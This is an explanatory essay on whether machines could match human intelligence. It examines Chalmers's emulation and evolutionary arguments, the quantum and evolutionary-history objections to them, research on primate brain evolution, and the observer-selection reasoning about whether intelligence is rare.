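# Can Machines Match Human Intelligence If It Depended on Evolution or Quantum Effects? Two Objections to the Possibility of AGI

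## What is the argument that machines could match human intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that matches human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Computer scientists have hoped to build one since the first modern computers of the late 1940s, and philosophers have debated for about as long whether it is possible. The case in favour usually starts from the facts that the human brain is a physical organ and that evolution, a process without foresight, made it. If variation and selection could turn matter into something that does mathematics and holds conversations, engineers, who can plan, should be able to do so too.

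Someone could accept both facts and still raise two objections to the conclusion. The first is that human intelligence needed particular selection pressures (features of the environment that cause organisms with certain inherited traits to leave more descendants), and engineers cannot supply them. The second is that neurons rely on quantum effects that a computer cannot reproduce. The strength of each objection depends on which premise it challenges.

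### Chalmers's two arguments

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wanted to know whether machines might one day become far more intelligent than people. That presupposes machines that equal people, and he gave two separate arguments for expecting those. The first is the emulation argument:

- E1. The human brain is a machine.
- E2. People will have the capacity to emulate that machine before long.
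- E3. An emulation of it would be AGI.
- Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AGI before long.

Several of the argument's terms have a special meaning. A machine is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body seems to fit that description, and Chalmers saw no reason to exempt the brain. To emulate the brain is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, which requires much less detail than copying it atom by atom. "Before long" means within centuries. Defeaters are anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to make other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest.

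E2 is the premise that needs the most support. Chalmers argued that a simulation can follow microphysical processes as closely as one likes, so a close enough simulation of the brain's physics would emulate the brain. He added that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no sign of a limit.

The second argument is the evolutionary one:

- V1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
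- V2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AGI before long.
- Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AGI before long.

V2 rests on the idea that evolution produced human-level intelligence with no prior intelligence to draw on, so people, who have some, should produce it much faster. Chalmers then tightened the argument by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" after "produced human-level intelligence" in both premises. This makes V2 easier to accept, because it now concerns only a process that had no supernatural help or freakish luck. It also makes V1 harder to accept, because anyone who thinks human intelligence was an extraordinary fluke will now deny it. The qualification therefore moves the doubt about luck from V2 to V1, where it is easier to see.

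Chalmers considered the emulation argument stronger than the evolutionary one. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on his article, he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role because of worries about the complexity of evolutionary history and about luck. He also observed that one sound argument is enough, so anyone who wants to block the conclusion has to refute both.

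### Why the argument measures intelligence by behaviour

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have both attacked E3. They argued that even if people could emulate a brain, the emulation would not necessarily have a mind or be intelligent. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but he did not want the argument to depend on that, so he stipulated that intelligence means behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour is just the physical output of a system. This makes E3 true almost by definition, because an emulation reproduces human behaviour.

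His reason was practical, since machines whose outputs look superintelligent would transform the world whether or not they had minds. Forecasters have made a similar choice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a literature review for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI mainly as the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

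The conclusion leaves open whether an AGI would be conscious. A person could accept every premise and still believe that an AGI would have no experiences. Chalmers believes that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would also have the important inner aspects of mind, but that is a further claim, and neither argument needs it. This matters especially for the quantum objection, because some of its defenders are mainly trying to explain consciousness. A theory on which quantum processes in neurons produce experience could be true without contradicting E2 or E3. It would count against AGI only if those processes also let people do things that a system without them could not.

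### The comparison with flight

Decades before Chalmers, the roboticist Hans Moravec made the evolutionary argument by comparing machine intelligence to the aeroplane. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes a 1976 passage in which he says that flying animals had "clearly demonstrated the possibility" of flight before people built flying machines. He thought natural intelligence was the same kind of demonstration, so he was very confident that people could match it "in short order".

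The first half of that inference is much stronger than the second. Birds prove that heavier-than-air flight is physically possible. Aeroplanes, which neither flap their wings nor were bred, show that engineers can reproduce a natural function by a different method. But people saw birds for centuries without managing to fly themselves, and someone watching birds in 1500 could not have worked out from them how much longer it would take.

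Flight is also a narrower target than general intelligence. When the research group AI Impacts (2020) compared evolved flyers with engineered ones, it chose two measures and noted many others it could have used, including hovering, turning and energy efficiency. A machine can beat every bird on one measure and lose on another, and people will still say it flies, but AGI by definition has to match people at nearly everything.

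### Possible, feasible and soon

Someone who says that AGI is possible may mean that the laws of physics allow it, that human engineers could build it, or that they will build it soon. Moravec conflated these claims, but a person can accept one without accepting the others. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a short response to one of his papers, firmly states that human-level AI is possible but makes no promises about when it will arrive. It argues that the computers of the day could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, but expresses doubt that the ideas of the day were adequate even with a billion times the processing power. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) admitted that after thirty years of effort, human performance in most areas seemed as elusive as ever.

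The three claims need different premises:

| Claim | From the emulation argument | From the evolutionary argument |
|---|---|---|
| Physics allows AGI | E1 and E3, and the modest assumption that an emulation could exist, whoever made it | V1, and the assumption that an artefact can have abilities that an organism has |
| Human engineers could build it | E2 as well, without "before long" | V2 as well, without "before long" |
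| It will come soon | E2 with a date, and no defeaters | V2 with a date, and no defeaters |

Most of the difficulty lies in the second and third rows. Shulman and Bostrom divided V2 into several steps. The first is that if evolution produced human intelligence, the task was "non-hard" for evolution. This means roughly that a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human brains, and that most planets with life end up with intelligence. The next step is that a problem that is non-hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers. The last is that engineers will probably solve, before too long, any problem that is not extremely difficult.

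The middle step needs support from outside evolution, as Shulman and Bostrom stress, because the history of life on Earth is not evidence of how good AI researchers are at finding algorithms. One could cite the researchers' track record, but that evidence is independent of evolution. Someone with enough confidence in researchers would not need evolution at all, because they would expect researchers to solve even problems that defeat blind search. A second version of the argument avoids comparing skills. It holds that engineers could run evolution itself, as a search program that varies and selects candidate systems, on computers fast enough to match what natural selection did. This version relies on a premise about computing power instead of one about human ingenuity.

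The evolutionary argument strongly supports the physical possibility of human-level AI and gives some support to its feasibility. By itself, it gives hardly any reason to expect human-level AI soon, unless "soon" is as generous as Chalmers's "within centuries". In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, because he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

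Sarma and colleagues call this a common argument for the feasibility of AGI and give it a section in their history of forecasting methods. They also describe a well-known forecasting model, Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020), which uses the total computation performed over the course of natural selection as one of its estimates of how much computing AGI might take. Language models drafted most of the review's text, under the direction of researchers who checked it, and no count of adherents supports the description "common". The review is fair evidence that people who forecast AGI still encounter the argument, but it doesn't show how many of them accept it.

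The same review shows wide disagreement about how soon AGI might arrive. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, it was 2116. In early 2026, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus, using an easier definition of AGI, estimated about 2033, and some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. Few of these people disagree about whether physics permits AGI.

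### Two meanings of "quantum", and the attack on E2

The quantum objection is easy to overstate, because in one sense everything in the brain is quantum mechanical. The bonds that hold a neurotransmitter molecule together exist because electrons occupy quantum states that extend over more than one atom, and the same is true of the bonds in a kidney or a plastic cup. A model of a neuron usually doesn't have to describe this quantum physics, which underlies all chemistry, explicitly. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard description of how a neuron fires, uses ordinary equations for voltages and currents and represents the chemistry with a few measured constants.

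A functional quantum effect is different because the effect itself processes information. The clearest example is in a quantum computer, whose basic units can be in several possible states at once. Those states keep fixed relations to one another that allow them to interfere, a condition called quantum coherence. The program arranges the interference so that wrong answers tend to cancel out and right ones tend to reinforce each other. If contact with the surroundings destroys the coherence, the calculation fails. By contrast, a laptop's chips depend on the quantum physics of silicon to work, but they don't use interference to calculate.

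Pointing out that the brain runs on chemistry, and that chemistry is quantum, therefore does not distinguish a brain from a laptop. A serious objection needs quantum effects to play a functional role in thinking, and it needs that role to be one a digital computer cannot reproduce. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, starting from the limits of formal proof in mathematics, argues that some human thinking is not computable, meaning that no step-by-step procedure a digital computer could follow would reproduce it, even with unlimited time and memory. He holds that certain quantum processes in the brain make this thinking possible. If he is right, digital computers will never match it, however fast their chips or good their programs.

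Most people read this as an objection to E2. It is not an objection to E1, since Penrose accepts that the brain is a mechanical system. Chalmers replied that the argument for AGI doesn't require an AGI to be a classical computer, or a computer at all. If the brain uses non-algorithmic quantum processes, engineers could try to use them too. In his later reply to the logician Selmer Bringsjord, who also places human thought beyond ordinary computation, Chalmers added that even a digital AI could direct physical equipment to build a non-digital machine.

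This reply defends the claim that physics allows AGI, but it does less to defend the other two claims. Chalmers argued for E2 mainly on the ground that simulation can get as close to the physics as anyone likes. If Penrose is right, a digital computer cannot do this. The remaining hope would be to build a device around a process that nobody yet understands, with no timetable for doing so.

E2 has other critics, who need no exotic physics at all. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, are strict materialists who argue that AGI is impossible because nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of the brain. Their target is a version of the emulation argument that starts from the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, the conjecture that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate any finitely realisable physical system. In that version the brain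 is such a system, and its state changes over time according to

$$U(t) = e^{-iHt/\hbar}$$

where $H$, the Hamiltonian, encodes the energies and interactions of all the parts, and $\hbar$ is a constant of nature. A universal quantum computer could then simulate the brain to any desired precision.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that this works only if we already have $H$ and the starting state. For a brain, that means describing roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles and the surroundings that constantly exchange energy and information with them. Nobody has such a description or a way to make the measurements it would require.

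They are right about that, and it weakens Chalmers's appeal to microphysics. It is less clear that it weakens E2, which requires only approximate patterns of behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith also argue against cruder models. They say human life is non-ergodic, meaning that what happens along one history need not match the average over all possible histories, so a system that learned from past data has no guarantee of coping with what comes next. But people have no such guarantee either, since only evolution and their own past prepare them for new situations, and AGI only has to do as well as they do. Evolution produced the brain without a mathematical model of it, so it isn't obvious that engineers who search or train for intelligence need one.

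### Luck and history, and the attack on V1 and V2

Chalmers listed several ways to resist the evolutionary argument, and two have proved durable. One is that evolution needed enormous luck to produce intelligence. In its strong form, the objection is that every step was mechanical, but the steps were so improbable that on nearly all planets with life they never happen. When V1 includes the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously", this objection contradicts it. The fact that intelligence evolved here doesn't by itself answer the objection, because only planets where intelligence evolved have observers (an observation selection effect).

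The other objection is that evolution needed an enormously complex history that people could never duplicate. This one grants V1 and denies V2. Its defender can point out that intelligence has disadvantages. Shulman and Bostrom note that it can require extra energy and a slower childhood, and that in very deadly surroundings few animals live long enough to benefit from learning. So it may take an unusual series of circumstances to make greater intelligence repeatedly advantageous over millions of years. If nobody knows which circumstances mattered, engineers who want to repeat the process do not know what to include in their artificial environment, and they do not have the resources to include everything.

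Arkady Plotnitsky, a scholar of cultural studies, raised a similar worry in the commentaries. Chalmers conceded that hundreds of millions of years of evolution involve far more complexity than a brain does. But he answered that V2 requires only a process that resembles evolution in producing an intelligent system, and that this process could take quite a different route from evolution's. He admitted he had no conclusive argument that the needed complexity is within reach, and said only that he would be surprised if it were not.

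The emulation argument would survive even if the history objection were correct, because copying a brain does not require repeating the evolution that produced it. The quantum objection also leaves room for machine intelligence. If neurons do exploit some delicate quantum process, natural selection produced it in warm, wet tissue without foresight, which is at least some reason to think that engineers could learn to build it too. A proponent of the history objection can reply that selection produced it only under special conditions, but this reply is weak until someone identifies those conditions.

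## Which evolutionary pressures might human intelligence have needed?

Biologists who try to identify those conditions usually start from how much energy the brain needs. It uses about 20% of a resting adult's energy, and Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, put the childhood peak at about 66%. Human children also grow their brains before their bodies. McElreath (2018) points out in *Sizing up human brain evolution* that other apes don't do this, and that it keeps us small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer. An organ with these disadvantages should shrink over the generations unless its benefits outweigh them. Yet brain size tripled over about four million years, from the australopithecines, our early upright relatives, to modern humans.

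The main explanations differ over what the extra brain was good for:

- **Social life.** An animal in a group has to keep track of allies, rivals and who owes what to whom. Competition might set off an arms race, because a cleverer rival makes one's own cleverness more valuable. Cooperation might reward the ability to coordinate with partners. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar developed the best-known version, the social brain hypothesis.
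- **Food.** Fruit ripens in scattered places at different times and often has a protective skin, so a fruit-eater has more to remember and work out than an animal surrounded by leaves.
- **Variable climates.** If wet and dry periods keep alternating, fixed habits that suit one period fail in the next. Animals that can invent new habits survive both.
- **Cumulative culture.** When each generation adds to what it learned from the last, there is more and more worth learning, and a brain that learns well pays better.

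These explanations can all be partly true. But they share a weakness as explanations of intelligence, because most of the tests measure the size of brains or brain regions rather than cognitive ability.

### Tests across living primates

Dunbar's original evidence, from 1992, was that primate species living in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer, which handles much of perception, memory and reasoning) relative to the rest of the brain. The share of fruit in their diet showed no such correlation.

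DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, repeated the comparison with more than 140 species, leaving out humans as an outlier. Earlier studies had used up to 43, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *What really made primate brains so big*. They compared brain size with diet, group size, and social and mating systems, controlling for body size and for how closely the species are related. Diet predicted brain size, but the social measures did not. Fruit-eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters, according to KPBS (2017).

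A richer diet could provide the energy that a large brain needs. In her essay on the study, *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien suggests that eating fruit also favors a larger brain because finding and opening fruit takes more thought. The anthropologist Katherine Milton made a similar argument in 1981 by comparing two kinds of monkey. Fruit-eating spider monkeys search an area over 25 times as large as leaf-eating howler monkeys do, and have brains more than twice the size.

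Dunbar told Smithsonian Magazine that the study had a serious flaw. He argued that diet constrains brain size while sociality causes it to increase, so it makes no sense to test them as competing explanations. He also thought the researchers should have measured the neocortex instead of the whole brain. A study he co-wrote gives this second point some support. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, pooled 44 published analyses and found that social measures are consistently associated with absolute brain volume and neocortex size, while diet is associated with brain size relative to the body. Which hypothesis has more support therefore depends partly on how brain size is measured.

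The answer also depends on the statistical method. Most earlier studies assumed in effect that a species adapts instantly to its present way of life. Grabowski and colleagues estimated how slowly brains adapt, so their method treats a species that recently began eating leaves differently from one that has eaten them for thirty million years. In their main sample of 128 species, both diet and sociality were linked to brain size. One of the largest increases came when species moved from a mating system in which one male's range overlaps those of several separate females to one in which both sexes have several mates. If species had lived under each system for the whole 73 million years of the primate family tree, the second would have produced brains about three times as large. Group size, Dunbar's original measure, had a slightly negative effect.

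They also read the diet result differently. It looked more like eating leaves had shrunk brains than like eating fruit had enlarged them, perhaps because leaf-eaters need a big digestive system, which leaves less energy for the brain. This explanation is closer to Dunbar's idea of a constraint than to a pressure for intelligence.

*Why did the human brain size evolve* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes two further problems that more species and better statistics can't remove. First, if brain size correlates with group size or unstable climates, the causation may run the other way, because brains that grew for some other reason could have let animals cope with larger groups or worse weather. Second, human brain expansion happened once, in one lineage, so whatever enlarged the brains of spider monkeys may not have enlarged ours.

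### Simulating the human case

One alternative is to simulate our lineage directly. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) models a population of females who divide their energy between growing brain tissue, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. Their brains hold skills that bring in energy. Each female faces a mixture of four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, against another individual, or with a partner against another pair. The researchers took the energy needs of tissue mainly from published measurements, let the way females allocate energy evolve, and tried every mixture of challenges to see which produced adults with human-sized brains and bodies.

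The best match to human proportions was 60% ecological challenges faced alone, 30% cooperation against nature, 10% competition between groups and almost no competition between individuals. Cooperation made brains smaller, because a female with a skilled partner needs fewer skills of her own. Arms races occurred, but they didn't settle at human proportions. When rivals became too clever, food was so hard to win that growth was no longer worthwhile, and females put their energy into reproducing early instead.

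In the model, hard foraging alone didn't produce human-sized brains. They evolved only if learning had weakly diminishing returns, meaning that a young female who already knew a lot still gained substantially from learning more. Culture might create that condition by giving her a large stock of other people's knowledge to learn from. However, this is an interpretation of a curve in the model, which contains no culture, so the simulation didn't test it.

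I would not lean on the 60/30/10 split.

The researchers fitted the model to known brain and body sizes by choosing the mixture of pressures that best reproduced them. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles count 26 parameters in the later version of the model. Twelve were estimated from data, and researchers adjusted several others by hand until the growth curves looked roughly right. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles know of few data on how early humans divided their time. Skills in the model also help only with obtaining energy. A talent for attracting mates or protecting children would bring no benefit, so the model is a harsh test of the social hypotheses.

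The simulated path to *Homo sapiens* matches the fossil record fairly well, but the simulated Neanderthals reach their full brain size too early. The simulated brain of *Homo habilis*, one of the earliest members of our genus, varies implausibly between 400 and almost 1,000 grams.

González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, then asked whether selection had acted on brain size at all. In this version the average brain size at age $a$, written $\bar{x}_{b,a}$, changes over evolutionary time $\tau$ according to

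$$\frac{d\bar{x}_{b,a}}{d\tau} = \iota \sum_j L_{a,j}\,\frac{\partial w_j}{\partial x_{r,j}}$$

Here $x_{r,j}$ is the number of mature ovarian follicles at age $j$, which determines fertility. The derivative is the gain in fitness from having more follicles, and $\iota$ measures the supply of mutations. The term $L_{a,j}$ measures how much inherited differences that enlarge the brain at age $a$ also raise the follicle count at age $j$. The equation includes no direct fitness benefit from a larger brain, so the brain doesn't evolve if every $L_{a,j}$ is zero. In the simulation, brains evolved to be larger because larger brains were associated with higher fertility later in life.

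In the model, survival is constant and fertility depends only on follicles, so direct selection on brain size is impossible by assumption. Brains are still useful because skills bring in the energy that the body, including the follicles, needs to grow. This indirect route turned out to be enough to produce a human-sized brain in the model, whereas an earlier analysis had concluded that selection must have favoured brain size itself.

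If González-Forero is right, human intelligence depended on a set of conditions rather than on a pressure for intelligence. Foraging was difficult and learning kept bringing benefits, which together tied brain growth to fertility. Some of his results do favour the history objection. Changing a single key parameter can make the simulated brain collapse, and under the settings for *Homo sapiens* a human-sized brain evolves only from ancestors that already grow large bodies. But these are limits on an organ that has to be fed from what its owner can gather, and they may not apply to machines.

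### Clever animals with different histories

Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of a similar trait in separate lineages, is a partial substitute for rerunning evolution. Crows and their relatives (the corvids) make tools and remember where they hid food. Octopuses solve puzzles and open containers, and elephants cooperate on tasks and remember individuals for years. Our last common ancestor with birds lived over 300 million years ago, and the one we share with octopuses was probably a small worm-like animal that lived more than 500 million years ago.

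Two studies published in *Science* in 2025 examined how independently bird and mammal intelligence evolved. Both looked at the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which includes the neocortex in mammals. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, García-Moreno and colleagues compared developing chicks, geckos and mice. Birds and mammals have sensory circuits with equivalent functions, but the neurons in them form at different times and in different regions of the embryo, which suggests that the circuits evolved separately. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Kaessmann and colleagues compared cell types in chickens, mice and reptiles. Most inhibitory neurons, which damp down activity, belonged to types that the animals shared. The excitatory neurons had diverged in much of the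 pallium, but not around the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Together, the studies suggest that birds and mammals inherited many of the same cell types but evolved some of their circuits separately. Neither study tested behaviour, and the birds in both were chickens rather than species known for their intelligence, such as crows.

The pressures on corvids, elephants and octopuses overlapped only partly with ours. Corvids and elephants have rich social lives with long relationships, and both have to find food or water that is scattered across space and seasons. Most octopuses live alone and die within a year or two, but like us they eat a variety of foods that take effort to catch and open. None of the three has anything like human cumulative culture, and it is hard to see how octopuses could develop it, since one generation dies before the next can learn from it. The role of climate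 is harder to compare, because all three groups include species that have lived through large climatic changes.

Research on carnivores also provides evidence against the idea that intelligence generally requires social life. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* (2012) found no support for the social brain hypothesis as an explanation of carnivores' overall brain size, and noted that bears and the weasel family are mostly unsociable but have relatively large brains. However, it found that more social species had a relatively larger cerebrum. *Why big brains* (2021) compared primates and carnivores, and linked brain size to ecology in both groups but to sociality only in primates.

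Complex social life, then, does not look necessary for octopus-level problem-solving. It may still be necessary for human-level intelligence, which none of these animals has reached. In slides on the subject, Carl Shulman lists the possibility that human intelligence evolves easily once an animal has a nervous system. He also lists the possibility that going from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human is itself a hard step, so improbable that it would be expected to take longer than a planet stays habitable. The observation selection effect makes it harder to tell which is right. Of the candidate pressures, cumulative culture is the one least weakened by the evidence from convergent evolution. Only humans have it in a highly developed form, and a single case cannot show whether it was essential for human-level intelligence.

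### Does intelligence require the pressure that produced it?

Even if biologists established that foraging and culture together produced human intelligence, it would not follow that intelligence requires them. A selection pressure explains why brains with a certain structure exist, but what a brain does today depends on its current structure.

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a case that separates the two. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, has no ancestors and no past. But since it is physically identical to Davidson, it walks out of the swamp, greets his friends and carries on writing his philosophy.

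Davidson did not conclude that Swampman has a mind, because he thought it could not recognise his friends, whom it had never met, or mean anything by words it had never learned. Ruth Millikan had reached a similar verdict in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), but her reason was that such a being has no history of selection. A malformed heart is still *for* pumping blood, because earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping it. Millikan thinks that beliefs get their content in a comparable way, from what the mechanisms behind them did for earlier generations, so a being with no such history has no beliefs, however well it talks.

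Many philosophers find this hard to accept, since Swampman could discuss its supposed lack of beliefs as fluently as anyone. Millikan replies that belief is a natural category, and that intuitions about imaginary creatures are a poor guide to natural categories. The disagreement is about what Swampman's states mean, and nobody in this debate denies that it would pass every test Davidson could pass. Chalmers and the forecasters define AGI by performance, so a machine could be an AGI and still lack beliefs in Millikan's sense. It might even have such beliefs if artificial selection can supply the right sort of history.

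The Swampman thought experiment shows that intelligent performance doesn't require an evolutionary history, but Swampman's brain comes from a stroke of luck that no engineer could count on. The thought experiment therefore refutes the claim that intelligence is impossible without a particular evolutionary pressure, but not the claim that producing it without that pressure is infeasible. Someone could still argue that the space of possible brains is enormous, that almost none of them are intelligent, and that selection under the right conditions is the only practical way to find one that is. To support this, they would have to show that other search methods fail, which the history of our own lineage can't show.

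### Abilities fitted to a human niche

A weaker objection is that evolution may have given humans a collection of abilities suited to our ancestors' lives, rather than a general power called intelligence. This objection does not depend on intelligence requiring evolution.

John Tooby, one of the founders of evolutionary psychology, defended this view in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015). His law is that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". A program for reading facial expressions works well because it relies on assumptions about faces, which are useless for judging whether food is contaminated. According to Tooby, there is no master algorithm to find, and adding transistors will not produce one. Evolution got its results by accumulating many specialised programs and solving the difficult problem of combining them. Each program must take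 over only where it helps, and programs that store information in different formats need a way to exchange it.

Tooby still thought AGI was possible, but he argued that it would be difficult. He wrote that machines that think like humans are plainly possible, because humans are such machines, and he expected engineers to build kinds of intelligence that evolution never tried. But if human ability is a large bundle of separately evolved tricks, engineers have many tricks to reproduce, and no single insight will be enough. That would weaken the hope that human foresight can quickly outdo blind search. However, he was writing in 2015, before single language models could program, translate and solve mathematical problems. Those models make his claim about adding more of the same look less secure.

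Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful sense, and that we think it is because we cannot perceive our own blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, often regarded as the greatest chess player ever. Ordinary computers beat him easily, so they consider him good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. They also cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking, which is easy for us and mattered to our ancestors' survival, is hard for computers, while chess is much easier.

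The AI executives Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain is general in the way a computer is, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

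That reply is correct, but it does little to weaken the case for AGI. An AGI has to match humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, not solve every possible problem, so if human abilities are narrower than we like to think, it has less to match. Brains that evolved for specialised purposes can also evidently be used very broadly. People learned to prove theorems about prime numbers and design microchips, though neither skill helped their ancestors leave more descendants.

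The objection is more persuasive about the skills that Moravec's paradox describes as easy for people but hard for machines, such as judging a stranger's mood or noticing that a plan will offend someone. These skills may have evolved over a very long time, and people struggle to explain how they do them, which makes them hard to specify for a machine. A system could therefore surpass humans at mathematics long before it matched them at everything else, and until then it would not be an AGI.

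## Could the evolution of intelligence have been a rare accident?

Even if human intelligence needed no special pressure, it may have needed a great deal of luck. The fact that it evolved on Earth, the only planet whose history we know, doesn't show that it evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom explain why by comparing two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, only one living planet in $10^{1000}$ does, because workable designs are so rare and so difficult to reach by small improvements. Under both hypotheses, every civilisation that investigates its own past will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, since planets where it didn't evolve have no one to investigate.

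This observation selection effect doesn't distort the evidence about every trait. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were absurdly hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so the fact that bats and dolphins have it is evidence that it isn't that hard to evolve. But we could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so its presence here doesn't give us the same evidence.

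Both versions of the evolutionary argument assume that intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution to produce. If that is false, engineers trying to repeat evolution might have to simulate it on an enormous number of planets before one succeeded. Engineers relying on their own ingenuity could no longer cite evolution as proof that the problem is manageable. Forecasts like Cotra's have the same problem when they use the computation in Earth's evolutionary history to estimate what AI would require, because evolution on Earth may have been very lucky.

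### Two theories of how to reason as an observer

Philosophers disagree about what people should infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom consider two principles:

- **The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA).** You should treat yourself as a random draw from your reference class, which is some set of possible observers, such as humans or intelligent beings.
- **The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA).** Given that you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over hypotheses on which few do, other things being equal.

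SIA is an addition to SSA, and "SIA" below means the two together. A thought experiment called God's Coin Toss shows how much the addition changes. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. He puts each person in a separate room, numbered from 1 upwards, and nobody can communicate with anyone else. Suppose you know all this and then learn that your room number is between 1 and 10. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

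Under SSA, heads and tails are equally likely until you learn your room number. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is. So your room number is strong evidence for heads:

$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{rooms 1 to 10}) = \frac{\frac{1}{2} \times 1}{\frac{1}{2} \times 1 + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{100}} = \frac{100}{101}$$

Under SIA, you start by thinking that tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because tails would create 100 times as many people. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, and the two cancel out:

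$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{rooms 1 to 10}) = \frac{\frac{1}{101} \times 1}{\frac{1}{101} \times 1 + \frac{100}{101} \times \frac{1}{100}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The SSA answer depends on the reference class. If the class contains only people who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms, SSA also gives one half. SIA gives the same answer whichever reference class you use, as long as it includes everyone with the same evidence as you.

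Shulman gives an example that makes SIA look like common sense. A radio show tosses a coin, then phones one random number from the directory if it lands heads and 100 if tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails much more likely. Whether this supports SIA depends on whether existing is like getting a call. People who don't get a call can notice that their phone is silent, but nobody can notice that they were never created.

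### What each theory implies about intelligence

Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the fact that we evolved is not evidence for or against Hard Intelligence. Every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are. Someone who thought Hard Intelligence was as likely as not should therefore keep that view until they consider other evidence.

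SIA is much more decisive. Non-hard Intelligence predicts about $10^{1000}$ times as many planets with observers like us as Hard Intelligence does, so SIA multiplies the odds of Non-hard Intelligence by that number. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if the biological evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable, a believer in SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false.

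However, SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, because it counts only observers whose evidence matches ours. We appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and we see no aliens. If intelligence evolved quickly almost everywhere, few civilisations would arrive as late as we did, and an earlier one might have colonised the Earth first. SIA therefore seems to favour a middling difficulty, where intelligence typically takes billions of years to evolve but does so fairly reliably. It also favours explaining the lack of visible aliens by obstacles that come after intelligence, such as interstellar travel being impossible.

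But SIA has consequences that many people find hard to accept. Under SIA, anyone who starts with even a tiny probability that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us must end up certain that it does. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, imagine a theory on which every planet has $10^{10^{100}}$ copies of itself on "other planes", and point out that SIA would make it hard to refute. Defenders of SIA can accept all this. Still, SIA settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence, which is a reason not to rest the case for AGI on it alone.

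### The evidence from convergent evolution

If we reason with SSA instead, the details of evolutionary history matter. The selection effect guarantees only that everything intelligence requires evolved at least once among our ancestors, so it is informative if any of it evolved again independently.

Suppose a step has an expected waiting time of $\beta$, and that after the conditions for it were in place there was a period $\tau$ in which it could have happened again. The chance of at least one more occurrence is

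$$1 - e^{-\tau/\beta}$$

When $\beta$ is much longer than $\tau$, this is roughly $\tau/\beta$. If a step typically takes a thousand times longer than the time available, the chance of seeing it again is only about one in a thousand. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that a second independent instance would rule out extreme rarity. Multicellular life, for example, seems to have evolved more than 40 times.

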